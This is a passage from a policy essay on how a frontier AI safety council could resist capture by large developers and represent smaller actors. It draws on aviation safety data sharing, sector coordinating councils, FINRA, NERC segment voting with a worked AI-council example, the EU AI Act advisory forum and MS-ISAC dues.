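The longer record supports the FAA's caution. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half in each decade for fifty years. If the 1998 risk is set at 100, that trend alone would have reduced it to 50 by 2008. The actual figure was 17, so about 50 points of the 83-point drop could have come from progress already under way. The remaining 33 would be due to CAST and everything else that was new in those years. This is only a rough division,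 because the long trend covers airlines worldwide and includes the years when CAST was working.

A few crashes can also change the numbers substantially. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts risk in "full planeload equivalents", where a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills half counts as 0.5. The 65 accidents in those 23 years added up to 13.9, so one more crash without survivors would have raised the total by about 7%. CAST also began the year after two crashes killed 340 people, and unusually bad periods tend to be followed by better ones. CAST probably did save lives, but the 83% doesn't measure how many.

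Pooled data can also fail to prevent an accident when nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years.

An AI council could copy the sequence of sharing data, adopting a common fix and checking the results later, but it would start with several disadvantages. Anonymity is much harder with six members than with 45 airlines, since a description of an unusual model may identify its developer. Airlines fly similar aircraft on millions of flights, so analysts can compare this year's alarms with last year's, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. Airlines rarely compete by advertising their safety records, so they lose little competitive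 advantage by sharing them. AI also has no regulator like the FAA, which can ground an airline that ignores a known risk.

AI also has no equivalent of the planeload measure. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, but outsiders learn of many AI incidents only when the developer discloses them, so a rise in reports could mean worse models or more honest companies. A council could begin with something easier to count, such as how many days a developer takes to notify the owner after discovering an intrusion. The figure was one day for Hugging Face and at least 29 for Medicare.

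## How do large firms shape a council's agenda?

Agenda-setting means deciding which subjects a body takes up, how it defines them and which it leaves out. For example, before a frontier AI council could measure how quickly developers report intrusions, someone would have to suggest the measure, define an intrusion and persuade the other members to spend time on it. A large firm can do most of this without winning a vote or breaking a rule, and its staff may believe they are just being helpful.

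### The cost of taking part

A seat on a sector council is usually free, but a member needs someone to read drafts, attend meetings and keep in touch with officials. If that person costs $250,000 a year, the expense is 1.25% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 million and 0.0005% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The larger company could put one person on each of ten working groups for 0.005% of its revenue.

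Under the charter of the Communications Sector Coordinating Council (2024), the executive committee meets every other week or as needed, and at least once a month. A representative who spends half a day on each fortnightly meeting gives up 13 working days a year, not counting any writing. Ordinary members have fewer meetings, but one that misses three votes in a row risks losing its vote and then its membership. The rule is sensible, but a firm whose only security manager is busy with a break-in is more likely to miss votes than a firm with a Washington office.

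The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few large members organise more easily than many small ones, even when all of them would benefit. Suppose better federal guidance would be worth $10 million a year to an industry in which one company has 40% of the business and 1,000 small firms share the rest equally. The big company gains $4 million, so it will pay for a $250,000 liaison by itself. Each small firm gains only $6,000, so none will hire one alone. They could hire a joint representative for $250 each, but somebody has to collect the money, and every firm would rather the others paid.

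Olson noticed that small firms can do well when a large firm pays for a representative, because they share the benefit. This holds when all the firms want the same thing, such as a prompt warning about a faulty firewall, but not when they disagree. If they disagree about whether the guidance should expect every firm to have security staff on duty all night, the firm that pays for the representative chooses what the representative argues for.

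### Chairs and first drafts

The communications council's executive committee has 13 voting seats. Five go to network operators or other eligible companies, five to trade associations, and three to either kind. The committee plans meetings, passes work to smaller groups, and screens applicants before the full council votes on them. Members elect the committee every year from a list of candidates that a working group draws up. There are no term limits, so a company that can spare an experienced person can keep that person on the committee for years.

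IT SCC's *Information Technology SCC Charter* (2023) puts an executive committee in charge of the information technology council's affairs. The charter restrains large members by limiting each organisation to one voting seat and requiring the committee to make sure that decisions are accessible to everyone in the sector. But it says only that the representation of smaller interests "can also be considered" in balancing the committee.

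Whoever writes the first draft may have more influence than the chair, who decides what comes first in a short meeting. If a draft on incident reporting offers deadlines of 15, 30 and 45 days, the discussion will probably be about those three. A member who wants 72 hours has to reopen a question that everyone else thought was settled, and needs the time and technical knowledge to write an alternative.

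At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI companies presented governments with their own proposal for a shared system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable. Those changes would be large, but they would still be amendments to a plan that the companies wrote.

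Executives from large firms often hold the senior posts on similar bodies. The Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC) advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. FCC's *Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council VIII* (2022) lists a Verizon executive as industry co-chair, and FCC's *CSRIC IX Membership, June 2024* (2024) lists an executive from Motorola Solutions. The same official from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was the other co-chair both times. It is unclear from these two appointments what either company gained, and a chair who knows the industry may simply run better meetings.

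Under ANCHOR-CI, large firms have less control over who leads a council, because CISA's director must approve its leaders. They can still influence drafting, because CISA needs people who can write technical proposals, and the largest companies employ many of them.

### Information that officials cannot get elsewhere

Officials who lack expertise naturally ask the people who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture, in which public policy comes to serve a private interest, is more likely when an industry changes fast, its firms know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI has all three features.

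If a council discusses a 72-hour deadline for reporting intrusions by AI agents, a developer might object that searching its records takes weeks, and officials would have little means of checking. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records in 2026. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for less than 20 days of that. Only OpenAI's engineers could know whether a narrower search would have found the same incidents for less.

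The developer can influence the result without lying, by bringing its most awkward technical problem to the meeting and leaving out the easy cases. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials have to debate on the companies' terms. Technical details do matter, and an impossible deadline would help nobody, but officials may hear from several experts about feasibility without hearing from anyone about what the public needs.

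### Definitions, thresholds and subjects nobody raises

The same former staffer thought large companies may want to turn their existing practices into rules, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. For example, if a rule required every developer to run a $5 million testing programme, a large developer that already had one would pay nothing extra, but a company with revenue of $20 million would have to spend a quarter of it.

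This is close to the theory that the economist George Stigler set out in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each firm gains a lot while the cost to each consumer is too small to fight over. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices or barriers that keep out newcomers. Part of his evidence came from weight limits on lorries in US states in the early 1930s. States tended to set looser limits where farms had many lorries, and where railways made mostly long journeys and so faced less competition from lorries.

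A coordination council cannot hand out subsidies or keep anyone out of a market, so Stigler's theory of regulatory capture applies to it only indirectly. The danger arises if an agency later turns the council's advice into a rule or a condition for winning contracts.

Firms can also use definitions to escape rules. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Companies also tried to raise the amount of computing power at which a model would count as advanced. Whether a company has any duties can depend on a single number in a definition, and that number gets far less public attention than the duties themselves.

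Some subjects never come up at council meetings. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies draw attention to text and image generation and away from the use of AI in surveillance, policing and war. Members of a council that works by consensus may also avoid divisive subjects, such as whether they are all releasing models too quickly.

A subject's absence from a council's agenda is poor evidence that a company kept it off. Developers might avoid discussing release dates because their lawyers warn them about antitrust law, and CISA, not the industry, left AI safety out of the agency's playbook for security incidents. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need a list of the subjects that members or officials suggested and the council turned down, which is hard to get because meetings are closed.

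### Who belongs to two of the councils

CISA publishes the members of each sector council but not how large those members are. The table's classification is therefore approximate, and it counts a company as large if the company or its parent group has annual revenue above about $10 billion. The names come from the 2025 versions of CISA's *Information Technology Sector Coordination Council* and *Communications Sector*.

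| | Information technology | Communications |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | About 32 | About 14 |
| Other companies | About 61 | About 17 |
| Associations and other non-profits | About 16 | About 19 |
| Total names | 109 | 50 |

Smaller companies outnumber large ones on both lists, by about two to one in information technology but only narrowly in communications. That counts against the idea that large firms keep smaller ones out. But the "smaller" group includes both Zscaler, a security company with revenue in the billions, and consultancies with a few dozen staff.

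The difference is clearest among the ten companies that belong to both councils, nine of which are large, including AT&T, Verizon and Samsung. The expense of a $250,000 post could explain this, since only a big company can easily pay for two sets of meetings. Or perhaps only big companies have enough business in both sectors to need two seats.

The communications list includes several associations for smaller operators, such as the rural broadband group NTCA, so a small company may be represented without having its own seat. How well it is represented depends on the association. Two of the European experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the largest companies may have more control over a trade association's decisions. That concern applies more to an association that has both very large and small members than to one for rural carriers.

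The council's annual report, CSCC (2024), states that small and medium-sized members can take part "robustly". A membership list cannot confirm this because it does not show who attends. In 2025, the information technology list still had separate entries for VMware and Splunk, although Broadcom had bought VMware, Cisco had bought Splunk, and both buyers were also listed. Attendance records and the names of each document's drafters would be much better evidence. CISA's *ICT SCRM Task Force Members* lists the participants in one group that prepares guidance on technology supply chain security. They include Accenture, Amazon and AT&T, and CISA says that small firms also take part, but the list does not show who wrote each document.

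OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the information technology list, though Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were. A new AI council would therefore have its own membership problem, because a few companies would hold nearly all the expertise from the start.

### When presence changes the result

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad policies that industry did not influence and good policies that industry helped to write.

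Most of the available numbers measure companies' access to government. Companies held 13 of the 22 seats on the DHS AI board, for instance. Wei and colleagues cite one count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and another in which 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. These figures don't measure what companies obtained through that access, and a government that is writing rules for AI companies has good reasons to meet them.

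Research on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, comes closer to measuring results because the agency's advisory committees vote in public. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or consultant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of them, but excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any vote studied. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered a longer period and found that members with ties only to the company behind a drug tended to vote for it, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not.

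Both studies count votes on questions that the FDA had already written, so they cannot detect agenda-setting, which is influence over which questions the committees received. The committee members were also mostly doctors and academics with outside income, while a council's members are company employees whose job is to represent the company.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) provides stronger evidence of influence on policy. It compares almost 1,700 public comments with the changes US agencies made to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. The agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but not in the direction other groups wanted. This doesn't prove that businesses' comments caused the changes, because businesses may have sent better evidence or asked for changes officials already favoured. The method requires the draft, the comments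 and the final rule to be public, so nobody could repeat it for a council whose meetings are exempt from FACA unless the council published its drafts.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and other organisations, asking which channels of industry influence on AI policy mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that identified it |
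|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| The industry's high status | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that developers were trying to keep out rivals. One said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had no market to protect. The other thought that training runs costing billions of dollars already kept out most newcomers.

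The interviews are good evidence of what informed people believed, but not of how often each channel worked. The researchers showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking about them, which may have encouraged some answers. They recruited partly through personal referrals and left out anyone working at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI.

Some of the experts' answers are also out of date. The leading developers now have large businesses to protect, so the first reason for doubting that they want barriers no longer holds. In early 2024, none of the experts thought companies were trying to gain influence through the design of regulatory bodies. By July 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each proposed such a body, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's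 release, which suggests that Anthropic is not trying to avoid supervision. OpenAI's Sam Altman favours an international forum led by the United States. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is based on a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

Later research has collected many more examples, but it also has difficulty showing whether corporate influence changed policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but reporters write more about conflict than about quiet agreement, and a company that repeats a claim does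 not necessarily change a law by doing so. Some of the patterns, such as breaking privacy or labour law, are not forms of influence over policy.

### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

In February 2026, nine large companies launched their own body to coordinate across sectors, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI). The founders were JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AIG, AT&T, Lumen and the energy companies Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they acted partly because the government had cut CISA's staff and ended CIPAC. ACI's chairman works for JPMorgan Chase and its executive director works for Southern Company.

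ACI's policy is to select a limited number of infrastructure operators with the resources to contribute to its projects. Its leaders also plan to consult other organisations, including small utilities, which the chairman thinks are often very good at handling a crisis and could teach the larger companies a lot. The plan to consult them seems sincere, but members choose the projects, and the organisations they consult answer questions chosen by others.

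The distinction could matter for the protocol ACI wants for national emergencies, such as a cyberattack that follows a hurricane. The protocol would cover who makes the key decisions. If there are too few generators, a bank's data centre and a town's water plant may both need one. No water utility or hospital was among ACI's founders. A small utility might know that the local hospital can manage for only a few hours without mains water, and that knowledge would be most useful before the members agreed on an order of priority.

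ACI also intends to advise the government on laws and regulations, and said at its launch that it would be "a central point" for planning across sectors. Cybersecurity Dive credits leaders of ACI's predecessor, which brought together finance, energy and telecoms companies, with shaping federal policy and the recommendations of a cyber defence commission set up by Congress. The article doesn't identify which recommendations would have been different without them.

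Nothing so far shows that ACI has favoured its members over smaller operators. The founders are paying for work that the government had neglected, and small utilities would benefit from much of it, as Olson's theory allows. Comparing the emergency protocol before and after ACI consults the small utilities would be a fair test. If the utilities had real influence, some of the protocol's priorities should have changed.

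### Would leading AI developers protect their lead?

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, the firm's head, Aidan Gomez, objects to letting a few dominant companies write the rules for everyone else. He made the same argument at an investment conference in Toronto. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. A council is one way to organise that consultation, so his argument applies more to its membership than to whether it should exist.

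Gomez's main historical example is credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Gomez points out that 25 years later there were still only three, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The commission had recognised a few others in between, but mergers brought the number back to three.

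The comparison is useful for a council because CISA has not published criteria for admitting members under ANCHOR-CI either. It explains less about what went wrong with the ratings. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings, and adding more agencies would not have removed that conflict of interest, because an issuer could still have chosen the most lenient agency. The AI companies that signed the White House Accord will choose their own auditors, so the same problem could arise however many auditors there are.

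The leading developers have a serious reply. Axios reports that all three of their chiefs would limit the rules to a small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If only a few companies can build such models, any discussion of them has to centre on those companies, and a small developer with much weaker models has little to report. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors in recent decades. It also warns that other groups, such as lawyers and health care companies, might try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI. But the paper came out more than a year before the three chiefs published their proposals, so it cannot settle the purpose of those proposals.

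The second part of the reply is that small groups speak more freely. A company can more easily judge whether to trust seven others than 50, and is more likely to notice if one of them never reports anything. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in 2026 eight large US telecoms companies formed a new ISAC where they can privately discuss newly found flaws and attackers' behaviour, with their own security chiefs on its board. Their industry already had an ISAC and a coordinating council, so the companies seem to expect a smaller group to work better, although it is too early to know whether they share more.

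Neither part of the reply fully answers Gomez. Candour is a good reason to keep the group small when members exchange jailbreaks or details of an attempted theft, but companies do not need the same privacy to propose a safety standard that others will have to meet. Axios notes that the big developers have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Newcomers would face this disadvantage even if the big developers cared only about safety, so the objection does not depend on whether FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is right to suspect their motives.

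The two accounts do predict different things once a council's advice starts to affect the rules:

| What to look at | If the rules protect the leaders | If the rules follow the gravest risks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with duties | Includes firms whose models failed to show any dangerous ability | Only firms whose models showed one |
| A newcomer with the same test results as a leader | Faces more conditions or a longer wait | Gets the same treatment |
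| Cost to the leaders | Close to nothing, because the rules match what they already do | Some leaders have to change their practices or delay a model |
| Warnings about shared dangers | Stay among the leaders | Reach any developer whose model has the same weakness |

The second row is the most revealing because it compares different companies at the same level of risk. Suppose a challenger's model gets the same results as a leader's in the government's tests for dangerous abilities. If the leader's review takes 30 days and the challenger's takes 120, the council or agency should have to explain the difference. There might be a good reason, such as weak protection against theft at the challenger's data centre, but that would be harder to accept if the same gap kept appearing over several years than if it appeared once.

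Comparing how different firms' models were reviewed requires the test results, dates and reasons for each decision to be public, or at least available to an independent auditor. The White House's framework for reviewing models was still secret in September 2026, so OpenAI's challengers could not check whether their models had been reviewed under the same rules as OpenAI's.

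## How can smaller actors be represented?

A council built around six or eight frontier developers would leave out most of the organisations its advice affects. These include start-ups, academic groups, civil society organisations, the businesses and public services that deploy models, and open-weight developers, which publish their models so that anyone can download, run and change them.

Some of these groups know things the large developers don't. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, announced the attack on its systems in July 2026 three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious.

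| Actor | What it may know | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | How a rule would work in a company with 20 staff | Warnings about shared flaws, a say in testing standards |
| Open-weight developers | How people change a model after downloading it | Warnings before release, since they cannot recall a published model |
| Academic groups | Weaknesses that companies missed or ignored | Access to evidence, a say in test methods |
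| Businesses and public services | What happens when a model fails in a clinic or a benefits office | Quick warnings that they can act on |
| Civil society | Complaints from the people affected | A hearing before officials settle the rules |

Smaller actors have different needs, and a seat on the council would not meet all of them. A hospital with a faulty model needs to be warned which function to switch off, but it does not need a vote. A start-up that may have to follow a testing standard wants influence over the council's advice, which requires a vote or a role in drafting. A consumer group may want to be heard before an agency turns the advice into a rule, which requires an early draft and enough time to reply.

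### Seats held by trade associations

The water sector has too many utilities to seat them all, so its council fills its voting seats through associations. Under the charter of the Water Sector Coordinating Council (2024), which dates from the CIPAC period, seven national associations appoint two voting members each. All 14 must come from water or wastewater utilities. The associations' own staff can join discussions and suggest motions but cannot vote.

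The council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs the votes of three-quarters of the voting members present. When all 14 attend, that means 11 votes, so two associations can block a proposal together, but one cannot alone. The losing side can record a dissenting opinion. The chair serves a single two-year term, which stops one utility from holding the post for long.

Small utilities do sit on the water sector's council. CISA's *Water Sector* lists the All Season Water Rural Water District as a member, along with New York City's environmental agency and American Water, a large investor-owned company. The council once elected the manager of Breezy Hill Water and Sewer Co. in South Carolina as its chair, according to AMWA, the association of metropolitan water agencies.

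The electricity council similarly brings together chief executives from investor-owned companies, publicly owned utilities and rural cooperatives, along with the heads of their trade associations. A small cooperative is therefore represented by people who run other cooperatives, usually larger ones.

An association may still speak mainly for its largest members. The American Water Works Association says in *Government Affairs Leadership* that its policy council includes utilities of all sizes, but this does not show whose view prevails when a big city and a village disagree. The water charter offers better protection by recognising several associations. The National Rural Water Association speaks mostly for small systems and AMWA for large city ones, so their disagreements can reach the council instead of ending inside one association.

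Ordinary utilities cannot easily check what their representatives do, because the council gives its minutes and records only to its members. An association could partly solve this by telling its own members how its two appointees voted.

An AI council could give seats to associations of start-ups, open-source developers, universities, hospitals and local governments. Large AI companies already belong to many technology associations, so the charter should deny a small-firm seat to any association that gets much of its income from those companies.

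### FINRA's reserved seats and public majority

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, reserves board seats for small, mid-size and large firms. Small firms, with up to 150 registered staff, and large firms, with at least 500, have three seats each, and mid-size firms have one. In April 2026 there were 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). In a single election for all seven seats, small firms could win every seat if each firm had one vote, while large firms might do so if votes depended on the number of staff.

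Only small firms elect the small-firm members of FINRA's board, and candidates must work for a small firm. In 2026 the board's nominating committee nominated nobody for the vacant small-firm seat, so candidates had to collect signatures to run. They needed signatures from 3% of small firms, or 86 firms. The same 3% rule required a challenger for the large-firm seat to get only five signatures, which takes much less time.

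These elected governors are a minority on FINRA's board. FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. The board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, according to FINRA. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organisation.

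A public majority helps only if its members stay independent. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations article, describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's attention shifts from the public's priorities towards the industry's. The article gives no example of this and no measure of how often it happens.

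FINRA's board shows why people worry that public members will favour the industry. At least two of its 12 public governors held senior industry jobs, one as chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and the other as chief financial officer of Piper Sandler. The full board appoints the public governors from its nominating committee's list, so industry governors help choose them. The chair is also an industry governor. This doesn't prove that the public governors favour brokers, since former insiders may be the quickest to spot a bad argument, and their voting records would be better evidence than their careers.

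An AI council could reduce the risk by letting universities and consumer groups choose the public members, and by excluding anyone who had recently worked for a developer or taken its money. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's composition is enough. They want non-industry funding for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", reserved seats for public interest organisations, and protected funding for work on rights such as privacy. Their advice concerns a FINRA-style regulator, like the planned standards authority, but a council that drafted standards would face the same conflict.

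### Voting by segment at NERC

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Anyone the standards materially affect can register to vote on them, with no financial barrier. Voters belong to one of ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers or small customers, and a segment with hundreds of voters has no more weight than a segment with ten.

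The formula comes from NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023). Let *a* be the number of yes votes in a segment and *n* the number of no votes. The segment's weight, *w*, is:

*w* = (*a* + *n*)/10, up to a maximum of 1

Overall support is then:

sum of [*w* × *a*/(*a* + *n*)] across the segments ÷ sum of *w*

A standard passes if at least 75% of the people who signed up for that vote respond and support is at least two-thirds. Segments with fewer than ten voters get less weight, which prevents a single voter from having the power of a whole industry.

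In one of NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 75% of voters support a standard (346 to 116), but segment voting lowers the figure to 69% because the 240 transmission owners who vote have no more combined weight than the ten grid operators. In another example, support reaches 83% but the standard fails because only 64% of the pool responded. Low turnout is a danger for a council with many small members, who may be too busy to vote.

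A no vote counts only if the voter explains it. This rule gives the drafters reasons they can address, but it favours organisations with staff to write the explanation. A council could let small members endorse someone else's explanation instead of writing their own.

NERC also hears from people who have no vote. It publishes a draft standard for at least 45 days, any interested party can comment, and the drafting team normally has to answer the comments in public before the standard can pass. The seat for small customers on NERC's technical committee belongs to an official of New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, a public advocate for people who pay utility bills. Google holds one of the seats for large customers, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). A public advocate could likewise speak for patients and benefit claimants, who are unlikely to attend an AI council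 themselves.

This process takes time, and NERC is changing it. Its board accepted a reform in February 2026 that includes a streamlined ballot (Mitchell, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, 2026). Ballot pools were still voting in July, when one standard passed with 88% support (NYSRC, *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary*, 2026). Some utilities fear that the reform will sacrifice quality for speed and that merging segments will give individual companies less say, according to NAES, a power services company. An AI council would face the same trade-off, probably in a harder form, because AI models change faster than power lines.

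### A worked vote in an AI council

Suppose an AI council has 100 voting members: six large developers, 20 smaller developers, 64 deployers and ten researchers. Someone proposes that public agencies buy models only from developers that have passed a $5 million security audit. The large developers have already paid for one. Most deployers find the idea reassuring. Most smaller developers cannot afford the audit, and most researchers worry that it would drive out the open models they study. Every member votes, and all the opponents give reasons.

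| Segment | Yes | No | Share in favour | Weight | Weighted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 6 | 0 | 100% | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Smaller developers | 4 | 16 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.200 |
| Deployers | 56 | 8 | 87.5% | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Researchers | 2 | 8 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.200 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 68% | 3.6 | 1.875 |

The proposal passes with 68% if each member has one vote and the threshold is two-thirds, but it fails under NERC's formula, which puts support at 1.875 ÷ 3.6, or 52%.

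The audit may still be a good idea, but its supporters have to win over some of the people who would bear the cost. If a cheaper audit for less capable models persuaded another 12 smaller developers, support would rise to 69% and the proposal would pass. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of proportionality, which matches requirements to a company's risk and capacity. The paper examines seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms.

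The formula also benefits large developers, who are 6% of the members but have 17% of the total weight (0.6 ÷ 3.6). One of their votes is worth about six times as much as a deployer's, which is defensible where they know the most about the subject. No segment can defeat a proposal alone, because blocking takes more than a third of the weight and even a full segment has only 28%.

Segment voting has a weakness, though, because small segments are easy to influence. The audit proposal would also reach 69% if six researchers changed sides, and a large developer that funds university laboratories might find that easier than persuading 12 competitors. The result also depends on how the segments are drawn. Splitting the deployers into businesses and public services would raise support from 52% to 60% even if no one changed their vote.

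NAESB, which sets business standards for the energy industry, had a rule in 2014 that no two board members in the same segment could come from the same or affiliated companies. An AI council would need to apply that rule across all its segments. Google develops models, deploys them in its own products and pays for academic research, so it could otherwise be represented in three segments. Researchers should also have to declare their funding and stay out of votes that directly affect a funder.

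### The EU's balanced forum arrived late

The EU's AI Act creates an advisory forum to give the European Commission and national governments technical advice on the act. The act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial with non-commercial interests and, among companies, smaller firms with larger ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 67*.

The Commission chose 174 members of the advisory forum from more than 700 applications and announced them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). They serve for two years. The forum also has five permanent members, according to FRA (2026). They are FRA itself, which is the EU's fundamental rights agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and three standards organisations.

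ECNL, a European group that works on non-profit law, reports in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that 36 of the forum's 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profits. That share, 21%, looks low for a forum that must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. But an organisation's legal form is a poor guide to its interests. A non-commercial university may be a public body rather than a registered non-profit, and a trade association for large companies can register as one. The act does not set percentages, so it is hard to show that the Commission broke the rule on balance.

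The delay in setting up the forum did more obvious damage. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to finish choosing the members. During the first half of 2026, officials worked on guidelines about banned and high-risk AI systems, and the EU negotiated the Omnibus, which postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems. The forum could not advise on any of this because it did not yet exist. In April, ECNL and more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers had to spend effort asking the Commission to set it up. A US council could avoid this with a rule against adopting advice until every segment has its representatives.

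The forum's size also limits what each member can do. The act requires only two meetings a year, and if all 174 members spoke for three minutes each, they would need almost nine hours. The European Commission says the forum can create temporary groups for specific issues. Those groups will probably do most of the drafting, so balance in the full forum will have little effect unless their membership is balanced too.

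### What happened when an ISAC began to charge

The Multi-State ISAC sends threat warnings to state and local governments, including school districts, hospitals and police departments. It was free for more than 20 years because the federal government subsidised it. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced a $10 million cut, and the centre ran on emergency money until the end of September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). It then depended on members' fees.

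| | 30 September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Total member organisations | 18,574 | 5,618 |

The total fell by 70%, for several reasons, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which collected these figures. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what its technology agency called "a shared operating picture". Some states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and decided membership was not worth the price.

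The 70% probably overstates the loss of protection. Some places joined when membership was free but made little use of it, and the centre removed these first when it began removing non-payers. John Gilligan, who runs the non-profit behind the ISAC, said the threat information it received was still as good as before. He has an interest in saying so, but the centre was collecting data from about 400,000 devices, only slightly fewer than before. The clearer harm is to the places that left, which no longer receive the warnings and may also pay more for cyber insurance.

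Tiered dues helped only partly, because the smallest towns pay the most relative to their budgets. Cybersecurity Dive reported that dues in the lowest of five tiers, for organisations with budgets under $25 million, would rise by $500 to $1,495 a year. That is 0.006% of a $25 million budget but 0.3% of a $500,000 one. In June the ISAC had 1,592 members in this tier and gave 254 of them a discount or free membership.

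A state can pay the membership fee for all its local governments, and 15 states had done so by June. These arrangements make more than 25,000 local organisations eligible, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together*, but only 2,895 had joined through them by June. The two figures may come from different dates, but the gap is too large for the fee to be the only obstacle. Many small governments may not know about the offer, or may have nobody to read the warnings.

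### Paying for smaller actors to take part

An AI council could charge each member a fixed share of its revenue instead of setting dues by broad tiers. At 0.001%, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay $200 a year and a company with $50 billion would pay $500,000. If a rule like CIPAC's banned membership fees, members would have to pay the dues to a separate information-sharing body. Higher dues should not bring extra votes, and large members should commit the money for several years so that they cannot threaten to withdraw it after a decision they dislike.

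Low dues do not cover the time that small organisations spend on council work. If a council paid 15 people from these organisations $1,000 a day for 12 days of meetings and reading, it would spend $180,000 a year, less than the $250,000 that a large company might spend on one liaison. There is a precedent in California, where the utility regulator can order a utility to reimburse a consumer group that contributed substantially to a case and could not otherwise have afforded to take part. The group has to cover its costs until the decision, so an AI council would do better to pay small members as they do the work.

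Some organisations will never join a council but will still need warnings. Each confidential alert should therefore lead to a public bulletin with instructions for users but no details of how to exploit the flaw. For example, a dentist whose booking assistant might reveal patients' names needs to know which version to stop using and when a fix will be available. ANCHOR-CI's regional councils could pass on these bulletins and report local failures.

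### A confidential group inside a broad council

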